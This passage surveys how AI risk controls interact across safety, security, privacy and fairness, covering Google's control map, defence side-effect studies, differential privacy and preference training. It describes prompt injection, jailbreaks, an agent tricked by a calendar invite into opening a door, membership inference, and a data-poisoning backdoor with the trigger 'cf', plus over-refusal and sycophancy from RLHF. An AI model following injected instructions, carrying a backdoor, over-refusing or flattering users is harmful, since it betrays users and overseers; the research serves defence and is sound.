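# AI controls that address several risks at once, and how they conflict

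## Risks, controls and the ways they interact

Many shops and offices have exit doors with electrically powered locks. Under the UK government's *Approved Document B volume 2 Buildings other than dwellings* (2019), the fire-safety guidance for England, these locks should unlock when the fire alarm operates, when the power or the system fails, and when somebody presses the override. This lets people escape a fire, but it also lets a burglar get in by cutting the power or by setting off the alarm, a method that Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) mention in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*.

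A control is any measure that reduces a risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether it changes the AI model, its surroundings or who may use it. Much of the literature calls this a mitigation. A control installed against one risk, its target risk, may also lower or raise other, non-target risks. For example, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an AI system can reach, so it contains the damage whether an outsider has hijacked the system or the system has gone wrong by itself. But logs that a company keeps to catch misuse also create a store of private conversations, which a thief or a careless employee can expose.

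### The systems and the risks

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The trained model writes fluently, but it will continue a request for a bomb recipe as readily as one for a cake recipe. Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters prefer, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

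An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell (a command line for running programs) or an email account. It works in a loop, in which the model reads the user's instruction and any material it has gathered, plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. According to *Focus on Agents*, Google's guide to agent security, a primary challenge is distinguishing the user's commands from untrusted material that arrives with them. Attackers exploit this difficulty through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

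Safety risk is the risk that an AI system harms people or its surroundings, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Security risk is the risk that somebody attacks the system itself, for instance by corrupting its training data or stealing its weights. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction. Industrial engineers often distinguish the two by cause instead. In her thesis on industrial control systems, Kriaa (2016) uses safety for accidents and security for malicious attacks. The two definitions classify misuse differently. When a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud, the cause is an attack, but the victim is outside the system. Qi and colleagues treat such a case as a security failure that leads to a safety failure.

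Privacy risk is the risk that information about people reaches somebody with no right to it. Qi and colleagues classify it under security, as a breach of confidentiality, but they also note that the provider of an AI service can be the threat, because it can read the logs on its own servers. A system can therefore fail to protect privacy even if no outsider ever breaks into it.

Fairness risk is the risk that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Qi and colleagues place it within safety, under alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. It deserves its own name because a control can lower the average harm while making the system worse for one group. For example, a filter is a classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them. It might stop most abuse but also block harmless messages in one dialect.

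### Four relations

Designers of railways and power stations encountered these cross-effects as they connected their control systems to outside networks. Engineers usually list four relations between safety and security measures: mutual reinforcement, antagonism, conditional dependency and independence. The list goes back to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010), and Kolb and colleagues took it from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues, 2015). For AI controls, plainer words for the first three are synergy, conflict and dependence.

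In a synergy, a control lowers both its target risk and another risk. Kriaa's example is message transmission, where engineers commonly attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents, so that the receiver can detect errors caused by noise. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code is computed with a secret key, so it detects both noise and tampering, and the plain checksum becomes unnecessary.

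A conflict arises when a control lowers its target risk but raises another, or undoes an earlier control's protection. The exit door is the textbook case. Kriaa also retells the story of a European luxury car that was stolen unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock if the car rolled over, which it detected by the weight on its roof, so thieves could unlock the doors by jumping on the roof.

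Kolb and colleagues give a condition that makes the idea of conflict exact. Let A mean that the lock is on, B that people come to harm in a fire, and C that a burglar gets in. There is a conflict when

P(B | A) > P(B | not A) and P(C | not A) > P(C | A).

Locking a door makes people more likely to be trapped in a fire but an intruder less likely to get in. Two designs can both have these opposing effects while one makes a far worse trade-off, and much engineering goes into improving the trade-off. The English fire guidance puts the lock's override on the side from which people escape, so an intruder outside can't use it. The guidance also allows security locks on some final exits of non-residential buildings, provided staff use them only when the building is empty.

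Dependence means that one control works only if another is in place. Railway signalling keeps trains apart only if nobody can tamper with the signals, so this safety measure depends on a security measure. Kriaa also gives an example in the other direction, in which safety functions can take priority on the operators' screens after an accident and displace the alarms that would reveal an intruder. In AI, a model's training to decline harmful requests depends on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the model's rules.

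Independence means that a control for one risk has no effect on another, and Kriaa argues that it is worth recording. For example, engineers may install a duplicate of a component in case the first breaks down, but this doesn't protect against an attacker, who can defeat both copies through the same vulnerability. Without a record of this, people might wrongly assume that the safety work had "naturally" covered security.

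The older literature offers more vocabulary than measurements. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 formal methods for analysing safety and security together. None of the methods introduced its own construct or a new metric for interactions between the two, and the survey's main conclusion was that engineers still understand these interactions poorly. According to the systematic review *From antagonisms to synergies*, researchers concentrate on harmful relations and barely analyse synergies, so a long list of published conflicts is weak evidence that conflicts are more common than synergies.

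### Why AI safety and AI security grew apart

According to Qi and colleagues, AI inherited the division between safety and security from other industries. Aviation has one system of governance for aircraft standards and flight procedures and another for passenger screening and cockpit doors, each with its own experts. Nuclear negotiators also handled safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues find the same division in American research funding. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a military research funder, paid for that work through a separate programme.

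The two fields also pose their problems differently. A safety researcher can usually treat hazards as fairly stable: collect many examples of what goes wrong, then train the system to do less harm on average. In symbols, the task is to find

min over θ of E[L(θ, x)],

where θ stands for the system's settings, x for a case from ordinary use and L for the loss. A security researcher faces an opponent who picks the case, and so works on

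min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x),

the worst that the opponent can do. A fault that ordinary use triggers one time in a million hardly moves the average. An attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

Qi and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes that specialists can make when they focus on only security or only safety. Security specialists may neglect a cheap measure that prevents accidents because a determined attacker can beat it. Safety specialists may trust a measure because it works on ordinary requests and overlook what a strong adversary could do. Post-training can lead to both mistakes, because it reduced accidental harm in the models of 2024 but jailbreaks bypassed it easily. Some critics dismissed those jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they extracted was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail had still failed, and that the same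 failure will matter more in a more capable model.

Their strongest evidence of a real drawback comes from outside AI. American medical device makers already worked under a risk-management regime for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. For AI itself, they count words in a 2023 technical report on a language model by Touvron and colleagues, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never using "security" in connection with attacks on AI.

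Qi and colleagues want both goals stated explicitly every time, rather than the two fields merged under one name. A lawmaker who takes "AI safety" to mean accident prevention may write rules that don't address attackers, whatever the researchers who proposed the term meant. The position paper does not estimate how much harm the division between the fields has done.

### Lost usefulness, raised risk and weakened controls

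Qi and colleagues also point to techniques that improve security but reduce safety. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs that an attacker might craft. This makes the model harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Depending on what people use the model for, that loss of accuracy may only make it less useful or may create a risk, and the two are easy to confuse.

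Over-refusal occurs when a filter blocks a legitimate request, such as a chemistry student's homework question. The student loses some time but nobody is in more danger, so this does not count as a conflict. Blocking a legitimate request becomes a conflict when someone's safety depends on the answer. Kolb and colleagues give the example of passwords on medical records, which protect patients' data but hinder staff in an emergency.

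Logs, by contrast, can increase privacy risk without making the system less useful. Users notice nothing as the store of conversations grows, and tests of how well the system does its job will not detect the added risk. Detecting it requires measuring privacy risk with logging on and off. Researchers have begun to make similar comparisons for language models trained against a single risk.

Two controls that each work well alone can weaken each other. For example, a release that unlocks a door when an alarm sounds can defeat the lock that keeps burglars out. Similarly, an AI provider that promises zero data retention, which means keeping no prompts or responses after processing a request, protects its customers' privacy but removes records that its own misuse investigators would read. To find such conflicts, a tester needs results with neither control, with each alone and with both together.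 This is one reason choosing a set of controls is harder than choosing them one at a time.

### Google's map of controls and risks

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework in 2023 as a public version of the framework it uses internally. It identifies 15 AI risks and, according to Google (2025), maps each one to a number of controls. Google's web page *Controls* lists 24 of them. Each entry briefly describes the control and lists who can implement it (the "creators" who build a model or the "consumers" who use it in their products) and which risks it addresses.

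| Control | What it does | Who can implement it | Risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output validation and sanitization | Blocks or cleans insecure output before it reaches an application or a user | Creators and consumers | Prompt injection, rogue actions, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data |
| Adversarial training and testing | Makes a model robust to hostile inputs | Creators and consumers | Model evasion, prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data, insecure model output |
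| Agent observability | Logs an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that people can audit them | Consumers | Sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions |

Model evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. Inferred sensitive data means personal facts that a model deduces but was not given. Rogue actions are unintended acts by an agent, whatever the cause. In one of Google's examples, an agent accidentally emails the wrong "Mike". In another, an attacker hides a rule in a calendar invitation that later causes the agent to open the user's front door. A control against rogue actions therefore covers both accidents and attacks, which Qi and colleagues found to be divided in research funding.

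Eight of the 24 controls are general governance and assurance measures, such as staff policies and incident response. Fourteen of the other 16 are listed against more than one risk, so the map records many hoped-for synergies. But it gives no figures for how much any control lowers any risk, and its entries have no field for risks that a control might raise.

In the row for agent observability, Google lists sensitive data disclosure as a risk that logging reduces, but omits that logging can also add to it. In *Focus on Agents*, Google warns under the description of the same risk that application logs may store entire interactions, including data from connected tools, and can become a vulnerable database of sensitive information. For example, a log that shows an investigator that an agent sent a confidential file to a stranger may also contain the file. Another control on the map, user data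 management, partly addresses this problem by having companies handle prompts and logs in line with users' consent, but the observability row doesn't refer to it.

None of the 15 risks concerns a system that treats one group of people worse than another. That omission is natural for a security framework, but a company that relied on the map alone would have no reminder to check whether its filters block some groups of users more often than others.

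## Training defences and what a model memorises

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviews seven kinds of defence against eight risks to security, privacy and fairness in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Unlike Google's map, it includes the risks that a control increases. Most of the seven are training defences, which work by changing a model's weights.

They conjecture that a defence can cause the side effects they found by changing how much a model overfits and memorises its training data, which changes its exposure to attacks that exploit either.

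### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does well on the examples it trained on but worse on new ones. Duddu and colleagues measure overfitting as the gap between the two accuracies. Memorisation concerns one record at a time. If record i has input x_i and label y_i, and f is the trained model, then the record's memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(f(x_i) = y_i after training with i) − P(f(x_i) = y_i after training without i).

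A cat photograph mislabelled "dog" would score near 1, because a model will label it "dog" only if it trained on that mistake. An ordinary cat photograph would score near 0, because the model would learn the same label from thousands of similar pictures.

A model can memorise training data without overfitting. Duddu and colleagues trained a network on a small artificial dataset. It did as well on new examples as on its training examples, but still had high memorisation scores because many of the training records lay close to the boundary between two categories. A developer who checks only accuracy on new data could therefore miss a privacy problem.

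In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, which could reveal that somebody was a patient at a particular hospital. Often the attacker only has to check the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for records it trained on. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. The closer the input is to the boundary between categories, the smaller the change needed.

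The framework breaks overfitting and memorisation down into factors, including the size of the training set, the number of rare categories, the number of attributes in each record, the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and how differently the model behaves on records from inside and outside the training set. For each defence and each risk, Duddu and colleagues note from earlier research whether it goes up or down with each factor. To predict an untested interaction, they look for a factor that the defence and the risk share. The defence should raise the risk if both go in the same direction with that factor, and lower it if they go in opposite directions. When several shared factors disagree, an expert has to decide which matters most.

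The table gives their findings for four defences. Poisoning means planting harmful records in the training data, and attribute inference means deducing a sensitive fact about a person, such as their race, from a model's outputs.

| Defence | Target risk | Other risks that rise | Other risks that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, unequal accuracy across categories | False claims of model ownership |
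| Outlier removal | Poisoning | Membership inference, attribute inference, discrimination | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference | Evasion, unequal accuracy across groups | Reconstruction of training data, attribute inference |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Discrimination | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Attribute inference (disputed) |

Outlier removal shows how memorisation can link these risks. Developers delete unusual records because poisoned ones tend to be among them. When they retrain the model, it memorises a new set of records, which become easier to identify. Records from minority groups can also look like outliers, so deleting outliers can make the model less accurate for those groups.

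Training a model to perform equally well for a small group can also weaken that group's privacy. The model may memorise more of the group's records, which makes membership inference against them easier.

### Two predictions and the limits of the conjecture

Duddu and colleagues report that their method agrees with published findings in most cases, but this is a weak test because they drew the factors from much of the same literature. Interactions that nobody had studied provide a better test. They listed 14 such pairs of defence and risk and tested two, choosing those for which they already had convenient code.

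Duddu and colleagues predicted that training a model for equal treatment would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. They trained networks on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with and without a procedure that hides race and sex in the predictions. They then tested how well an attacker's network could recover each person's attributes from the prediction alone. With ten attributes per person, the procedure raised the attacker's average error from 0.85 to 0.95, but lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the procedure gave no extra protection, which they had also expected, because having more attributes already makes reconstruction difficult.

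The other prediction was that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would reveal facts about its training data as a whole. The explanations were scores for how much each attribute had influenced a decision. An attacker used them to guess whether women made up 50% of the training data or some other share, and did better than chance for most of the shares tested. Larger networks leaked more. For one explanation method, the attacker's accuracy rose from 48% on a network with 5,762 parameters to 70% on one with 733,314.

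This experiment compared the attacker only with random guessing. An attacker who sees the predictions without explanations may also beat chance, so the result shows that explanations contain the information but not how much risk they add. The effect of the number of attributes is also unclear. With the same explanation method, accuracy fell from 81% with 15 attributes to 50% with 35, as Duddu and colleagues had predicted, but the 70% result came from a network that used all 42.

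The framework shows correlations and may omit other causes. For several pairs, including most of those that involve poisoning, the defence and the risk share too few factors for a confident prediction. The framework tracks rare categories, which may not correspond to minority groups of people. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers, and researchers have had to measure side effects in language models separately.

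### Measuring interactions with Amulet

To compare a defence's effects across risks, researchers used to have to combine software written for different attacks. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) compared 11 existing libraries and found none that could test a defence against a risk it was not designed for. The paper's library, Amulet, puts attacks, defences and measurements for eight risks behind one interface. A user trains a model with and without a defence, runs the same attack on both, and repeats the procedure several times to avoid mistaking chance differences between training runs for an effect of the defence.

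Waheed and colleagues used it on one of the 14 unstudied pairs, adversarial training and attribute inference. The shared factors had suggested that adversarial training would lower the risk, although Duddu and colleagues warned that another factor might dominate. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one strength of training but fell back to 67.8% at the next. Waheed and colleagues generally treat changes of less than five percentage points as insignificant, and drew no firm conclusion.

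They also suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal, but the evidence is thin. The attacker trains a copy on the original model's outputs, and the attack's success depends on how often the two models agree. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, agreement was 84% under the weakest adversarial training and 87% under the strongest. But a copy of an undefended CIFAR-10 model also reached 87% in a separate experiment in the same paper. On census data, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals 99% of the time, more than any copy of an adversarially trained model.

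Amulet cannot yet apply two defences during the same training run, so predicting which defences work well together remains a separate problem.

### How adversarial training can expose training data

In adversarial training, the developer takes a training image and looks for a small change that makes the model's error as large as possible. The developer usually calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. The total change is limited by a budget, such as 8/255, which lets each pixel move by at most eight of its 255 brightness steps, a change a person would hardly notice. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly, and does the same for the rest of the training set, making new alterations as the model changes.

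Adversarial training aims to keep the model's answer the same when any image it might meet is altered within the budget, but the developer can enforce this only around the training images. Each training image in effect stands for many slightly different copies, so it influences the model more than it would in ordinary training. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 96% accurate on altered training images but only 47% accurate on altered images it had never seen. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the model stays confident. If it does, the image was probably in the training set.

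Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect for six defences. Three of them trained on altered images as described above. The other three calculated a limit on the worst error that any alteration within the budget could cause, and trained the model to reduce that limit. The attacker had to say whether an image came from the training set, and half of the images did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To compare models, Song and colleagues used the attacker's advantage over guessing:

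advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5).

| Images | Attack accuracy, no defence | Highest attack accuracy with a defence | Growth in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (38 people) | 55.9% | 76.1% | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2 times |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 times |

Further experiments support the explanation that adversarial training gives the training images more influence over the model. When Song and colleagues applied adversarial training to half of the CIFAR-10 training images, attack accuracy was 67%, compared with about 75% when they applied it to all of them. Attack accuracy also rose with the perturbation budget, from 67% at 2/255 to 76% at 8/255. They then removed 60 training images in groups of ten and retrained the models each time. The adversarially trained model's confidence in the missing images changed more than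 the ordinary model's did.

Adversarial training did not always increase the leak. On Fashion-MNIST, the three defences based on a worst-case limit lowered attack accuracy from 57% for the undefended model to between 50% and 53%. The defended models fitted even their training images poorly, with less than 90% accuracy, so they had little information to leak. A defence can therefore appear to protect privacy only because the model has learned less.

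Song and colleagues made the attack easier by choosing the confidence threshold that worked best on the images they were testing. A real attacker would have to estimate it, for instance by training similar models. They also reported an average over all images, which can hide a few people at much greater risk than the rest. Song and Mittal (2020) addressed the averaging problem in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* by scoring each record's risk. They also built stronger attacks and found that existing defences against membership inference worked less well than their designers had reported.

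Later research also suggests that the leak should be small when a model overfits little. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof by Hayes and colleagues that a larger training set reduces overfitting in adversarially trained models, and with it the risk of membership inference. When Waheed and colleagues tested undefended models with a newer attack, a well-trained classifier of celebrity photographs was not vulnerable. The attack worked only after they deliberately overfitted a model, and even then it identified only 2.7% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the other records. These models had no adversarial training, so the tests do not recheck the 2019 result, but they suggest that the size of the leak it found would depend heavily on how much a model overfits.

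### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits directly how much one record can affect a result. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, X a dataset, X′ the same dataset with one record changed, and S any set of possible results. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, give the standard definition, under which M is differentially private if, for every such X, X′ and S,

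P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. If δ is zero, the procedure has pure differential privacy. Otherwise it has approximate differential privacy, in which δ allows a small additional probability that the limit fails.

The formula limits how accurate membership inference can be. Let S be the set of results that lead an attacker to say a person's record was in the data. Under pure differential privacy, the attacker is at most e^ε times as likely to say this when the record was in the data as when it was not. If ε is 1 and the attacker wrongly flags 1% of people outside the data, the attack can identify at most 2.7% of the people in it.

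Developers usually train a private model with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training uses gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how changing each weight would change the model's error. DP-SGD alters the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute a separate gradient g for each.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
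3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the weights.

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise hides the contribution that remains. Each update adds some privacy loss, so the developer adds up the losses over the whole run to find the final ε.

The same two steps can make a model less accurate for small groups. For example, a batch might contain 95 examples from a large group and five from a small one. The model already handles the large group well, so each of that group's gradients has a length of 0.5, while each of the small group's has a length of 10. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, the small group contributes 50 to the sum and the large group 47.5. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 leaves the large group's contribution unchanged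 but cuts the small group's to 5, so the small group's share of the total falls from about half to about a tenth. The noise is the same size for both groups, so it obscures the small group's smaller contribution more.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019. According to a survey by Duddu and colleagues, private training widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and lowering ε widened it further. The size of the effect varied with the model's design. Other research in the survey found that records from rare categories also get weaker privacy protection in practice, so the people who lose the most accuracy may not gain the most privacy.

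Private training can also make evasion easier, because it leaves training records closer to the boundary between categories. Some early tests suggested the opposite. Many evasion attacks use a model's gradients to find a harmful change to its input, and DP-SGD can make those gradients useless to an attacker without making the model more robust, so attacks that don't need gradients still work. But Duddu and colleagues cite a study in which some DP-SGD settings did produce robust models, and they consider the question open.

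### Group privacy and poisoned data

A limit on the influence of one record also limits the influence of several, which gives differential privacy a use against poisoning. Suppose that an attacker changes k records. We can go from the clean dataset to the poisoned one by changing one record at a time, and with pure privacy each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. After k changes,

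P(outcome with poisoned data) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome with clean data).

Suppose a spam filter trained on clean data would have a 1% chance of letting a certain message through. If ε is 0.5 and the attacker alters four records, that chance can grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, to 7.4%. If ε is 8 and the attacker alters only one record, the factor is about 2,981. This puts the upper limit far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

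The calculation also explains why duplicates weaken privacy. If a person's record appears ten times in the training data, removing that person changes ten records, so the protection must be calculated with 10ε instead of ε.

Waheed and colleagues tested the effect on poisoning in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless string "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records the label the attacker wanted. The attack worked when the trained model gave that label to a review containing "cf", and the table shows how often this happened.

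| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD prevented almost the whole attack when there were 67 poisoned records, but it was useless against 3,367. Testing only one of these amounts would have badly misled readers about the defence. DP-SGD reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews by up to 2.0 percentage points when ε was 8, and by up to 7.6 points when ε was 1.

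Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, under which protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. But the formula's guarantee becomes useless at far fewer records than the measured protection did. With 67 records and an ε of 1, the factor is e^67, a 30-digit number. DP-SGD stopped this attack, but there is no proof that it would stop a better one that used the same number of records.

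Clipping may account for much of the benefit. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that reached this conclusion for smaller models, and in their own results an ε of 8 protected nearly as well as an ε of 1. They also cite a study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, so the Llama result may not hold for other models and attacks.

ONION, a defence aimed at poisoning, did better when there were many poisoned records. It deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context. It kept the attack's success rate between 7% and 8% at every level of poisoning and lowered accuracy by about two points. The trigger was the string "cf", which is easy to spot, so ONION might not work as well against a trigger made of ordinary words.

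### When robustness and privacy support each other

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* concerns a different kind of robustness from adversarial training, so it does not contradict the finding that adversarial training exposes training data. Adversarial training protects a finished model against altered inputs. Hopkins and colleagues study procedures that still give a good answer when somebody has corrupted part of the data they learn from. This kind of robustness is much closer to differential privacy, which also concerns what happens when records in the dataset change.

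Even this kind of robustness doesn't give privacy by itself. Suppose five employees earn $30,000, $34,000, $38,000, $45,000 and $60,000. The median is $38,000, and stays there if somebody changes the highest salary to a billion dollars. But publishing the median reveals one employee's exact pay, and if that employee got a small rise, the published figure would change too. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that privacy needs a result that is insensitive to ordinary records as well as to outliers. Privacy must also hold for every possible dataset, whereas robustness makes sense only under assumptions about where the data came from.

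Hopkins and colleagues close the gap by choosing the answer at random. They score each possible answer by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust procedure to produce something close to it. They then pick an answer with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score). In the salary example, $38,000 has a score of 0. $45,000 has a score of 1, because changing the lowest salary to $70,000 would make $45,000 the median. A median of $1 million would require three changes.

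Changing one record changes any score by at most 1, and therefore changes each answer's probability by at most a factor of e^(2ε), so the method is private. Robustness makes it accurate, because a badly wrong answer would require changing many records and so has a tiny probability. For example, with 1,000 salaries, about 500 would have to change before the median reached a million dollars.

There are many more wrong answers than right ones, however, and their small probabilities add up. The method therefore needs enough data to outweigh them. For the average of d measurements that follow a bell curve with known spread, Hopkins and colleagues show that the number of records has to be roughly

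d/α² + d/(αε) + d × log(R)/ε,

where α is the acceptable error and R is a limit on how large the true average could be. This leaves out constants and a term for the chance of failure. With 100 measurements and an acceptable error of 0.1, the first term is 10,000, which is the cost of estimating the average at all. The second term, part of the cost of privacy, is 1,000 if ε is 1 and 10,000 if ε is 0.1. Moderate privacy is therefore fairly cheap here, but strong privacy can double the data required or more.

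The basic method can take impractically long to run, although Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, including this one. Pure privacy also requires the limit R, since without it there would be infinitely many wrong answers. The theorems concern quantities such as averages and regression coefficients, so they don't show that a robust method for training a neural network could be made private with a similar trade-off.

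Conversely, Hopkins and colleagues cite a proof that a purely private procedure is automatically robust if it fails rarely enough. This follows from group privacy: corrupting k records multiplies the chance of failure by at most e^(kε), so a small enough chance remains small.

All of this assumes one trusted party holds the data. In distributed learning, many machines keep their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. Some of the machines may be malicious, and the honest ones may have to hide their data even from the server. Allouah and colleagues (2023) describe a trilemma between privacy, robustness and utility in this setting.

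A simple calculation shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose that 10,000 machines each hold a number between 0 and 1, typically near 0.5, and the server wants the average with an ε of 1. A trusted server could collect the exact numbers, reject any outside the range and add noise once to the average, typically about 0.00014. If the machines don't trust the server, each must add noise to its own number before sending it. The noise in the average is then about 0.014, a hundred times as large.

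The noise also makes malicious reports harder to detect. About 4% of the honest machines would now report a number of 3 or more, so the server can't simply reject such reports. If 100 malicious machines all sent a 3, they would move the average by 0.025, whereas a trusted server that rejected numbers above 1 would limit the shift to 0.005. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the reports, can reduce the noise each machine has to add, but it prevents the server from inspecting individual reports for signs of poisoning.

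## Training a language model against one risk and its effect on others

Duddu and colleagues traced many side effects of defences in classifiers to overfitting and memorisation. A language model does far more than classify inputs, and post-training adjusts weights that it uses for every task, so researchers have mostly measured the side effects directly. They score a model on several risks, train it against one, and score it again.

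### Preference training with no particular risk in view

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made an early measurement of this kind. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training based on people's choices between pairs of answers. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had built around helpfulness and harmlessness.

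The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the preferred answers. It then learns from the comparisons, for which Li and colleagues tried two methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and adjusts the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

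−log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model drifts from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the frozen copy and the rejected answer becomes less likely.

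| Test | Average result of the training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise immoral acts | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | Both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Answering factual questions correctly | Fell by 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing personal information the user had asked it to protect | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
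| Writing toxic text | No clear change | A small rise in the first stage, then a fall |

The toxicity result shows how the training data can cause a side effect. In this data, 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The models therefore learned some toxicity by imitating the preferred answers, then lost about as much when trained on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers.

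Li and colleagues suggest that stereotyping rose because raters reward answers that go along with the user, which teaches the model to agree. The design of the tests fits this explanation but also makes the results harder to interpret. The stereotype test counts how often the model says yes when asked whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement. In the ethics test, the model must say whether an act is immoral, and the right answer is always yes because every act described is immoral. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would do worse on the first test and better on the second.

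### Seven training defences

The preference data in that experiment covered general helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas a training defence targets a particular risk. Xiangtao Meng of Shandong University in China is the first author of the two largest studies of how such defences affect other risks in language models. The table describes the seven defences that the two teams applied themselves. Several use unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

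| Defence | Target risk | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Harmful answers | Trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the safe one as the preferred answer |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | Harmful answers | Slightly changes the numbers that represent the words of a harmful request, in the way most likely to provoke an unsafe answer, and trains the model to respond safely anyway |
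| Safe Unlearning | Harmful answers | Tries to remove harmful knowledge, so that a jailbreak has less to draw out |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Private information | Treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer and makes it less likely than under a frozen copy of the model |
| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | Private information | Pushes the model's internal activity on the text to be forgotten towards a fixed random pattern, while keeping it steady on other text |
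| Unbias | Stereotypes | Unlearns stereotyped associations and retains their opposites |
| Task-vector editing | Stereotypes | Trains a copy of the model to be more biased, then subtracts a scaled version of the resulting change in weights from the model |

### Nine risks before and after a defence

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions. They made 18 of the defended models by applying every defence in the table except CAT to Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters. The defences' inventors had published the other 14, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters.

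Their method, CrossRiskEval, gives each model nine scores, and a higher score always means more risk.

| Category | Measure | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | How toxic the model's replies to jailbreak prompts are |
| Safety | Misuse | Share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Share of harmless requests that it refuses |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Errors in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
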